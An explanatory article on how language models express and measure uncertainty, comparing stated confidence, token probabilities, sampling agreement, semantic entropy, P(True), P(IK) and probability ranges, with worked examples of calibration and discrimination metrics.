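# Uncertainty as a built-in output of AI systems

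## What would it take for uncertainty to be part of an AI system's output?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a system's output is to be wrong. Many systems report this estimate with the output. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a program that reads eye scans and reports a percentage for retinal disease. A doctor would probably treat a patient at 30% differently from one at 0.1%, although the disease is unlikely in both. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, returns prose, which shows how sure the model is only if the wording happens to convey it or the user asks. The confidence a model states when asked often matches neither its own behaviour nor how often it is right. Researchers have proposed several ways to make uncertainty a standard part of the output. At least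 three different quantities are called "uncertainty", so judging these proposals requires some care about which one is meant.

### Probabilities inside, text outside

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text that the network uses for the next step. Training shapes the probabilities in two stages. The network first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with sample dialogues and rewards until it behaves like an assistant.

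A language model computes a probability for every word it produces, but the user normally sees only the word. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, has a model sort headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the default reply is just "Art". With an optional setting switched on, GPT-4o mini also returned the word's log probability, −0.028 (about 97%), and the runner-up, "Sports", at 1.4%.

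Developers cannot convey a model's uncertainty about a claim just by displaying its token probabilities, because those apply to particular strings of characters. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, as Rudner and Toner point out, but each requires different predictions about the next word. A low probability may therefore mean only that there are many ways to phrase the answer. A high probability does not guarantee that the answer is correct. OpenAI gave a model an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and had it judge whether there was enough information to answer two questions that the article only partly covered. The model returned "False" for one at 99.14% and "True" for the other at 99.59%. In its guide, OpenAI warns that such figures measure certainty in a classification, not its correctness.

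Even this imperfect number is not always available. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from GPT-5 series models stating that reasoning models do not support the logprobs setting. Post-training may also make the probabilities less reliable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites growing evidence that base models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right, and that post-training degrades this calibration and leaves the assistant more overconfident.

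A user can ask a model how sure it is. The reply, called elicited uncertainty, is generated the same way as the answer, by drawing tokens from probabilities. Nothing in this process forces the number in "I'm 95% sure" to be related to the underlying probabilities. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which promotes a rival kind of model, goes further and argues that a model has learned how people talk about confidence but not how often people who talk that way are right. That claim is too strong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) note earlier findings that larger post-trained models can sometimes put useful estimates into words.

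### Three quantities and the gaps between them

Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of a little-known engineer in ten separate conversations. Six replies give 1961, and the other four give other years. When asked how sure it is of 1961, the model answers "95%". Someone then checks a large batch of birth years the model gave for other obscure people, with about the same agreement and stated confidence, and finds that 40% are right.

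The stated confidence is then 0.95. The intrinsic confidence, how likely the model is to give an answer with the same meaning if the question comes up again, is 0.6. Yona and colleagues define it as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict the answer in question:

conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) · (number of the k repeated answers that contradict A)

Here four of the ten sampled answers contradict 1961. "I think it was 1961" or a full date in 1961 would not count as a contradiction, so differences in phrasing do not affect the count. Ten samples give a rough estimate (for six out of ten, a 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.83), and there are other ways to estimate the same quantity. The reliability, or how often answers of this kind are right, is 0.4.

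| Pair | Difference | Name of the gap | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and intrinsic confidence | 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 | Faithfulness gap | Repeated answers from the model |
| Intrinsic confidence and reliability | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 | Intrinsic calibration gap | Repeated answers and the truth about many of them |
| Stated confidence and reliability | 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 | Stated calibration gap | Stated figures and the truth about many answers |

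The two gaps, 0.35 and 0.20, add up to 0.55, but they should be kept apart because closing the first leaves the second. If a developer got the model to report its intrinsic confidence exactly, the model would be faithful, and its "60%" would accurately describe that confidence. The figure would still be 20 points too high as the probability that its answer about the engineer is right. In a worse case, all ten replies give the same wrong year. Intrinsic confidence is then 1, so a faithful model gives the user the wrong year with complete confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

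They also argue that faithfulness is more attainable than calibration, since the thing to be matched lies inside the system. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, treats calibration as a model's description of its own expected behaviour. It concedes that, unlike in its other cases, the model cannot compute the target by itself, so someone has to supply the right answers. Even if faithfulness is feasible, present models may not achieve it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, also distinguish between matching the model's own confidence and matching the facts, and they report poor results on the first.

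The invented numbers are plausible. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small open models, of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on ten-option exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They recorded whether each answer was right, the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, and the confidence it reported in a follow-up call. Because the whole answer is one letter, that probability is roughly the chance of drawing the same letter again, which makes it close to intrinsic confidence. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the letter probabilities.

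Two of the five models show how differently the total error can divide. In Llama 3.2 3B, the letter probabilities missed actual accuracy by about 9 points on average, while the stated figures missed it by about 63, so nearly all of the error arose in putting the network's confidence into words. In Gemma 3 4B, the stated figures were off by 78 points, but the letter probabilities were already off by 50, so stated figures that matched them exactly would still have misled users badly. On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two kinds of error was typically near zero or even favoured the stated figures. The large gaps therefore apply to small models on hard questions, not to language models in general.

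### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives fifty answers at 0.9 and gets forty right, and gives fifty at 0.6 and gets twenty-five right, each bin is off by 0.1 and the ECE is 0.1. A hundred answers at 0.95 with forty right would give an ECE of 0.55, as in the birth-year example.

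ECE is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the probabilities are calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it with ten equal-width bins, using two common measures of confidence. One was the raw probability of the chosen letter, and the other was that probability divided by the total probability of all valid letters. Papers report both versions under the same name. For the same model and answers, switching between them changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

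Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard academic questions, uses a root-mean-square variant of calibration error, which squares the differences before averaging to give large ones more weight. Its prompt asks each model for an answer and a confidence. When the benchmark first came out, the models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. In autumn 2026 the leading entry answered 54.8% correctly with an error of 39. Two systems just below it had almost identical accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but differed widely in how well they judged their own answers, with errors of 20 and 51.

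The Brier score works answer by answer. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the distance between that and the confidence, and averages; lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. The engineer's birth year shows how this works. If the chance of being right is 0.4, stating a confidence q costs on average

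0.4 · (1 − q)² + 0.6 · q²

which comes to 0.54 for a stated 0.95, to 0.28 for 0.6 and to 0.24 for 0.4, the lowest value that any q can reach. Reporting the intrinsic confidence truthfully would thus remove most of the avoidable penalty in this example, though not all of it. With a different split between the gaps it might remove very little.

Calibration leaves out something that matters to anyone who has to decide which answers to trust. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and its common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms it is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, carries a higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take ten answers, six of them right, and three ways of attaching confidence to them:

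| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 on the six right answers, 0.85 on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The constant 0.6, an example that Yona and colleagues use, is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about any particular answer. The scheme with 0.95 and 0.85 is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every mistake. A developer with enough checked answers can fix the overconfidence by relabelling the numbers, but this would not make the constant more informative, because every answer would still get the same number.

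Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer, and usually that confidence isn't even calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when a prompt only asks for a percentage, post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.71. AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when confidence was low, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual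 questions. The exact percentages depend on the distributions chosen for the simulation, but the general finding does not. A well-calibrated model may still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

An intrinsic confidence of 0.6 can arise for unrelated reasons. In the engineer example, the model lacks a fact. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a different example, in which a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user has not named. A model that gives one country's date six times out of ten and another's four times also has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, yet both dates may be correct. A good reply would be "In which country?", because "I'm not sure" would misleadingly suggest that the model lacks the answer. Such ambiguities are common, and *Position* cites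 a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, contain them.

Researchers traditionally call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain however good the model became, because the data are noisy or the question leaves something out. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the usual definitions of both terms contradict one another. In their main example, a learner has to estimate the probability of an event, and its data leave only two candidates: the event is certain, or it is impossible. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining candidates, which is at its maximum here because no two candidates could disagree more. Others define it by how many candidates remain, which makes it close to zero because only two are left. A further group defines it by distance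 from the training data, and can't say how large it is without knowing what else the learner has seen.

The term "irreducible" is just as problematic, because whether an error can be reduced depends on which models one is willing to consider. If you fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains no matter how much data you collect, but switching to a curve can reduce it. Experiments with the standard estimators don't settle the matter either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests in which estimates of the two supposedly separate kinds of uncertainty were highly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The boundary between the two can also move during a conversation, because a chatbot can make an unanswerable question easy by asking for the missing detail.

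Kirchhof and colleagues still find the two terms useful in training and in choosing what data to collect. For a chatbot's output, it seems more practical to classify uncertainty by the response it calls for, which may be to look something up, ask the user, or accept the uncertainty. Like them, Yona and colleagues think a single number is too little. They want the system to show the source of its uncertainty, and they add a further source, uncertainty about how the model is supposed to behave. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that a number has one clear advantage when the recipient is another program, which can compare a number with a threshold but would have to interpret an explanation.

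### A working test of a first-class output

"Uncertainty legibility" would be a natural name for what is wanted, but the phrase has no settled definition, and "legibility" already has a job elsewhere. In research on human-AI interaction, as *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) explains, legible behaviour is behaviour that reveals its underlying objective, such as a robot's first few steps when they already make clear that it is off to deliver coffee. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, chose a neighbouring word and treated measuring, communicating and using uncertainty as one subject. None of these authors supplies a criterion for when uncertainty counts as a proper part of the output. The five conditions below are a working test and have no standing in the literature as a set. An expression of uncertainty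 is a first-class output if:

1. the system gives it unasked;
2. it belongs to a particular claim;
3. a mechanism meant for the purpose produces it;
4. a user can read it without access to the model's internals;
5. someone can check it against a named quantity.

Uncertainty counts as part of a system's output only if the system gives it without being asked. This excludes the confidence figures used to calculate calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, because the prompt requests them. The uncertainty must also be attached to a claim, which excludes the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. That notice is true, but like the constant 0.6, it is the same for every answer and so doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Flagging a specific date or line of code, as Yona and colleagues suggest, would be enough to meet this condition.

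The requirement of a mechanism is the most open to dispute. A mechanism can be a training objective, a separate component or a dedicated field in the reply, as long as developers built it to convey the model's uncertainty. They can then inspect and repair it when it goes wrong. One could argue that no mechanism is needed if a model's casual "probably" tracks its intrinsic confidence well. But a good match on one set of questions may rest on a shortcut. Yona and colleagues worry about models that learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, which imitates the style of doubt and may fail on other questions.

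Token probabilities are not readable for ordinary users, who never see them, and asking a model to state its confidence in words does not always work either. In tests by Karmakar and Chatterjee, one wording of the prompt got a usable confidence figure from Mistral 7B in only 0.2% of cases on a simple task of judging sentiment, while other wordings mostly worked. Finally, for the output to be checkable, users must know what the number measures. "90%" might describe how often the model would give the same answer or how often it is right, and a user who does not know which cannot tell whether the figure is accurate.

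The "95%" attached to the engineer's birth year meets the conditions on attachment and readability but fails those on default and mechanism. Whether anyone can check it depends on what the percentage refers to, which the output doesn't specify. The eye-scan program does better because it reports a percentage by default, for a particular scan, in a form that a doctor can read and later compare with the diagnosis. But Rudner and Toner caution that developers train such classifiers mainly to be accurate, so a score of 99.9% may be no safer than one of 95%. They add that such a program has to divide its percentages among the categories it was trained on, even if someone feeds it a picture of a squashed bug. A developer could add a mechanism for estimating uncertainty and meet all five conditions, and the numbers could still be wrong. Meeting the conditions establishes only that the system gives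 an uncertainty estimate that a user can check. The estimate's faithfulness, calibration and discrimination still have to be measured.

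## How does asking a model for its confidence differ from measuring it?

When a user asks a language model how sure it is, the reply is just more text. Measuring its confidence means treating its behaviour as data, either by reading the probabilities behind the words or by repeating the question and counting how often the same answer comes back. In the invented case of the engineer's birth year, counting gave a better estimate of the model's reliability than asking did, but that isn't always true. Some well-known methods combine asking with measuring.

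### Percentages and phrases

The simplest way to ask a model for its confidence is to request a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises two early studies of this approach that are still the usual references. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that chat models trained on human feedback could state percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but the percentages were still too high when the prompt simply asked for one. In 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of asking and found that the models' stated confidence was miscalibrated with all of them.

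Later researchers also reuse both groups' prompts. Tian's group asked for the four best answers, each with a confidence, and kept only the top answer's confidence. Xiong's group had the model write out its reasoning before giving its confidence. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tried both prompts on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three sets of questions. Asking for four answers separated right from wrong better than the plain request in five of the six comparisons, though AUROC never rose by more than about 0.03. Writing out the reasoning first did worse in five of the six.

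Plain requests also work much better on large recent models than on small ones. When simply asked for its confidence, GPT-5 gave percentages that had an AUROC of 0.86 on MMLU-Pro exam questions. Small post-trained models do far worse, and they tend to state near-maximum confidence whatever they answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57.2% of the 1,000 correctly. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance.

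A model can also express its confidence in a phrase such as "probably". To evaluate these phrases, researchers have to convert them into numbers, usually with a second model. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used Llama 4 Maverick as the judge. Their instructions to it included sample answers with scores, such as 0.8 for one that began "I think" and 0.6 for one that began "I'm not really sure about this". The resulting score therefore depends on the judge's conventions as well as the first model's wording. The prompt also told each model to hedge if it was uncertain, so the hedging was not spontaneous.

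### P(True) and P(IK)

Researchers can ask a model about its confidence without having it state a percentage. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with the answer attached and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. Instead of letting the model pick a letter, they read the probability it assigned to (A), which they called P(True). This method belongs partly to each approach because it asks the model a question in words and measures the probability of a reply.

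"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school maths and programming. It measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With twenty examples from the same task, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. This difference in accuracy grew with model size.

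The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from other sources. They did well when the true and false answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, and models of every size could more easily sort answers from smaller models into right and wrong. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own errors may be borderline plausible to it, or that it may be overconfident about what it wrote. They also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own earlier text from text that someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore better understood as a judgment about a claim than as introspection.

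P(True) improved when the researchers sampled five answers to the same question, listed them all in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model whether one of them was true. The improvement was marked on tasks with short answers and smaller on programs and worked solutions. If the list contains "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once, the model has some evidence of how often it gives each answer, so this version of P(True) includes a small measurement of agreement.

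P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is estimated before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model that gives this estimate after it reads a question. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". This trains the output to predict how often the model will answer that question correctly, so it forecasts reliability rather than intrinsic confidence. They also tried having the model write the forecast as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains.

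On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated questions the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. On last-word prediction, its forecasts were uniformly low and very poorly calibrated. Training on every task except school maths raised the AUROC to 0.853 on last-word prediction and 0.752 on school maths.

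Accurate P(IK) scores may not reflect self-knowledge, because the predictor could be learning which questions are hard for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at forecasting its own success than the other's, which suggests that some of the signal is specific to the model, but the effect was small. P(IK) can also be high because a guess is likely to be right. In an example the researchers credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random.

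### Token probabilities and agreement

To measure confidence in an answer longer than one token, researchers need a way to combine the tokens' probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact string, which shrinks as the string gets longer. Tao and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean:

confidence = exp((1/n) · Σ log p(token i))

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.78. The geometric mean removes the penalty for length but still depends on wording. It may also hide uncertainty about the answer itself. In one study, the model wrote a short explanation before choosing an option, and the mean covered the whole response, so a low probability for the chosen letter could have little effect on it if most of the other words were predictable.

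Repeated sampling avoids the problem by counting answers and ignoring how likely each wording was. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, so if a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4, the leading answer comes up 60% of the time. At temperature 0.7, a common choice, it comes up 64% of the time, and the same model looks more certain. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret unless its temperature is known.

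### Semantic entropy

The share of samples that support an answer leaves out how the remaining samples are distributed. In the engineer example, the four replies that disagreed with 1961 might all name 1963, or they might name four different years. Intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.6 either way. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, distinguishes the two cases. It is zero when every sample agrees and grows as the samples split into more numerous and more equal groups. In this example, it is 0.67 with one rival year and 1.23 with four, in units called nats.

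Entropy over raw strings would count differences in wording as uncertainty, so Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which counts meanings. Farquhar's group used it to detect hallucinations (fluent but false output) in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later paper on hallucination detection, writes it as

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) · log p(C | x)

where x is the question and each C is a group of answers with the same meaning. The method has three steps:

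1. Draw several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Take the entropy of the groups' shares.

If groups of answers with the same meaning hold 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90 nats. If a model instead answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, the entropy over strings is 0.69 nats and the entropy over meanings is 0. To turn the entropy into a detector, a developer sets a threshold and flags any question whose entropy is above it. A detector based on strings would flag the Paris answer as doubtful, although the model gave an answer with the same meaning every time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the original version of the meaning-based method as highly competitive with other detectors.

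A separate language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, usually groups the replies. Under a strict test, two replies belong together only if each implies the other. "He was born on 12 March 1961" implies "He was born in 1961", but the reverse does not hold, so the test puts them in different groups. Semantic entropy can therefore be above zero even when a model's answers are all compatible and differ only in detail. Yona and colleagues instead count contradictions, and would find none between these two replies.

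Semantic entropy also gives a single score for the whole question. If the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the user sees a score of 0.90 whether they receive the most common answer or the rarest. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims by sorting 25 new samples into those that imply the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither, then taking the entropy of the three shares. But entropy only measures how divided the samples are, so the score would be zero whether all 25 supported the claim or all 25 contradicted it. The share of supporting samples therefore seems safer as a label for a particular statement.

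Grouping answers by meaning may be unnecessary when they are short. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four commercial models and compared semantic entropy with entropy over the extracted answers. The AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.609 to 0.799 with semantic entropy and from 0.643 to 0.799 with entropy over the extracted answers. These similar scores are little evidence about open-ended questions, because the two methods are almost the same by construction when the answers are numbers, option letters, or a record of whether the output obeyed an instruction, as they were here. The AUROC also varied by task. It was 0.963 for obeying instructions such as "use no digits" and 0.656 for multiple-choice questions.

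### Which gives the better estimate?

Tao and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 80 models of 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They measured confidence from a stated number, the hedging in the explanation and the token probabilities, all taken from a single response to each question. On average across the models, hedging gave the best calibration and discrimination, by roughly 10% over the runner-up.

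Weak models partly explain that average. Many of them failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to give such responses low confidence. Those responses were also often wrong, so the judge's scores separated right answers from wrong ones even though the models had expressed no doubt. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses, on average, because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. Among stronger models, the advantage of phrases largely disappears. For GPT-4.1, the number and the hedging both had an AUROC of 0.748, and for DeepSeek's reasoning model the number did better, 0.776 to 0.741. GPT-4.1's token probabilities were the best calibrated of its three signals, with an error (ECE) of 0.074, but the worst at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.684.

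For the Qwen3 family of open models, Tao and colleagues also drew ten further answers and measured how many agreed with the original. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the AUROC:

| Model | Stated number | Hedging | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.356 / 0.763 | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.334 / 0.628 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.320 / 0.712 | 0.299 / 0.732 | 0.363 / 0.572 | 0.226 / 0.734 |
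| Qwen3 32B | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.218 / 0.705 | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.082 / 0.817 |

For these models, counting how many answers agree gives a better confidence estimate than asking the model. Agreement had the lowest calibration error at every size shown, and at 32 billion parameters its discrimination was also much better.

Yang and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With five samples per question on MMLU-Pro, the frequency of the answer had an AUROC of 0.765 for GPT-5, compared with 0.859 for the plain request. For Gemini the figures were 0.638 and 0.733. P(True), which they also class as a sampling method, did worse than the plain request on every dataset with both models. One likely reason is that five samples give only a coarse measure. Five answers can divide into groups in only seven ways, and a strong model will often give the same answer all five times, so its wrong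 answers get the same score as its right ones. A stated percentage can still vary among those questions. More samples would make the measure finer but would not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

Very high scores for sampling can be misleading. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities. But the sampling score is based on how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. It shows that the model tends to get a question right either every time or never. A user without the key could observe only how much the answers agree, and agreement might score much lower.

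### Why next-word training can calibrate meanings

Agreement among samples tracks the truth to some extent, which is a little surprising because next-token training never scores the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample a model 50 times, reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and define the model's semantic confidence as the share of replies that give the most common answer. The model is semantically calibrated if that share matches how often the most common answer is right.

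Their explanation starts from the training loss, which for each piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its favourite answer for a certain group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss from the choice between that answer and all others is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats

If the model put 60% on its favourite answer, the loss would be 0.673. A simple rule would therefore improve its predictions: whenever confidence is 70%, reduce the probability of every wording of the favourite answer until the total is 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss. They assume, but don't prove, that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The assumption is plausible and has some theoretical support.

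A language model, however, has to apply the rule one token at a time. To make a "Paris" answer less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording is settled. This requires the network to estimate in advance how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a model will be calibrated wherever it can easily learn to forecast its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The forecast has to match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are true. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make the forecast for Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes. The models with the most accurate forecasts were also the best calibrated.

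They ran more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, with two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a sentence, and those under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. The calibration often failed in two situations:

- *After some kinds of post-training.* Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate sample dialogues were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. Preference training doesn't use the loss on which the argument depends.
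- *When the model reasons step by step.* On maths problems, a model usually cannot forecast its final answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident on school maths, because the commonest answer was almost always right but won only a weak plurality of the samples.

They also expect failures on questions that differ from the training data as a whole, such as a test built around common misconceptions.

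These failures limit how far the result applies to chatbots. Sampling gives calibrated confidence for a base model that answers immediately, but most people use a post-trained assistant, often one that reasons first. Even for the base model, the calibrated confidence applies only to the most common of 50 sampled answers. A user who asks once gets a random sample, so when the most common answer has a semantic confidence of 0.6, four in ten users would see a different one.

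Tao and colleagues seem to contradict part of this, since they found that both post-training and reasoning improved the uncertainty estimates of Qwen3 models. But the two studies measure different things. To score well on Tao and colleagues' test, a model has to follow a format and report its confidence, which base models are bad at. It reports that confidence after it has finished reasoning, when it can judge the work it has written. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues concerns what the network can forecast before it has written anything. A reasoning model could well be good at assessing its finished answer even if it is poor at forecasting it.

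### A range instead of a number

All these methods produce a single number, which Kirchhof and colleagues and Yona and colleagues consider insufficient. Yang and colleagues propose that models give a range instead, following a branch of statistics called imprecise probability. They prompt the model to give the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible probability for each candidate answer. If the lower figures add up to more than 1, a program repeats the request.

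For a question with several candidates, the overall imprecision is at most

1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

and they use this bound as their score. Take two candidates with probabilities of 0.48 to 0.52 each. The imprecision is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, which suggests a model with good grounds for treating them as equally likely. If both ranges run from 0.1 to 0.9, the imprecision is 0.8, which suggests ignorance. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases.

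The range measures only how much knowledge the model lacks. To measure how open the question is, Yang and colleagues use another prompt, based on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's definition of probability through betting. The model sets a price for a bet on each answer that pays a dollar if the answer is right, and the prices must add up to a dollar. The entropy of the prices indicates the question's ambiguity.

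Researchers tested whether the two scores diverge in an artificial task where they could control both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini was given words paired with scrambled versions and had to work out the scrambling rule. Some output letters were randomly in lower case, which made several answers equally acceptable. When the researchers added more random lower case, the betting score rose and the width of the ranges stayed roughly the same. When they supplied more examples, the ranges narrowed as the model's errors declined, but an ordinary stated confidence still indicated high uncertainty.

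On real questions with one right answer, the gain from ranges was uneven:

| AUROC for detecting errors | Plain percentage | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 |

MAQA and AmbigQA are collections of open-ended questions, and these figures use only the unambiguous ones. Ranges helped Gemini by four or five points and made almost no difference to GPT-5. For questions with several valid answers, the betting prompt detected the ambiguity better than the other methods tested.

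The proposal partly answers the objection to a single number. It separates an open question from missing knowledge, which no single percentage can do, but it needs two requests and two scores. The figures still come from asking the model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume it interprets the prompt correctly and reports its uncertainty more or less rationally. They do have one piece of evidence that the ranges are connected to the model's behaviour. On AmbigQA, the model's chosen answer matched the one with the highest lower probability more often than it matched the answer picked by any other rule they tried.

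Ranges are also harder to check than single percentages. If a model gives a range of 40% to 90% for each of a hundred questions, anything from 40 to 90 right answers is consistent with it, and a range from 0 to 100% can never be wrong. A fair test has to score both accuracy and narrowness. AUROC scores neither directly, because it measures only how the widths rank the answers.

### What each method costs

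Cost and access often decide the choice between these methods before accuracy does.

| Method | Extra work per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage or phrase | A few more words; a judge model if a phrase has to become a number | Text |
| P(True) | One short call, plus several sampled answers in the stronger version | Token probabilities, or repeated calls to estimate them |
| P(IK) | One reading of the question, after training on 30 marked answers to each training question | The model's weights, and an answer key for training |
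| Token probabilities | None | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Typically 5 to 50 answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | The same, plus a model to group the answers | Text |
| Probability range | One call, plus another to list candidates if the question is open-ended | Text |

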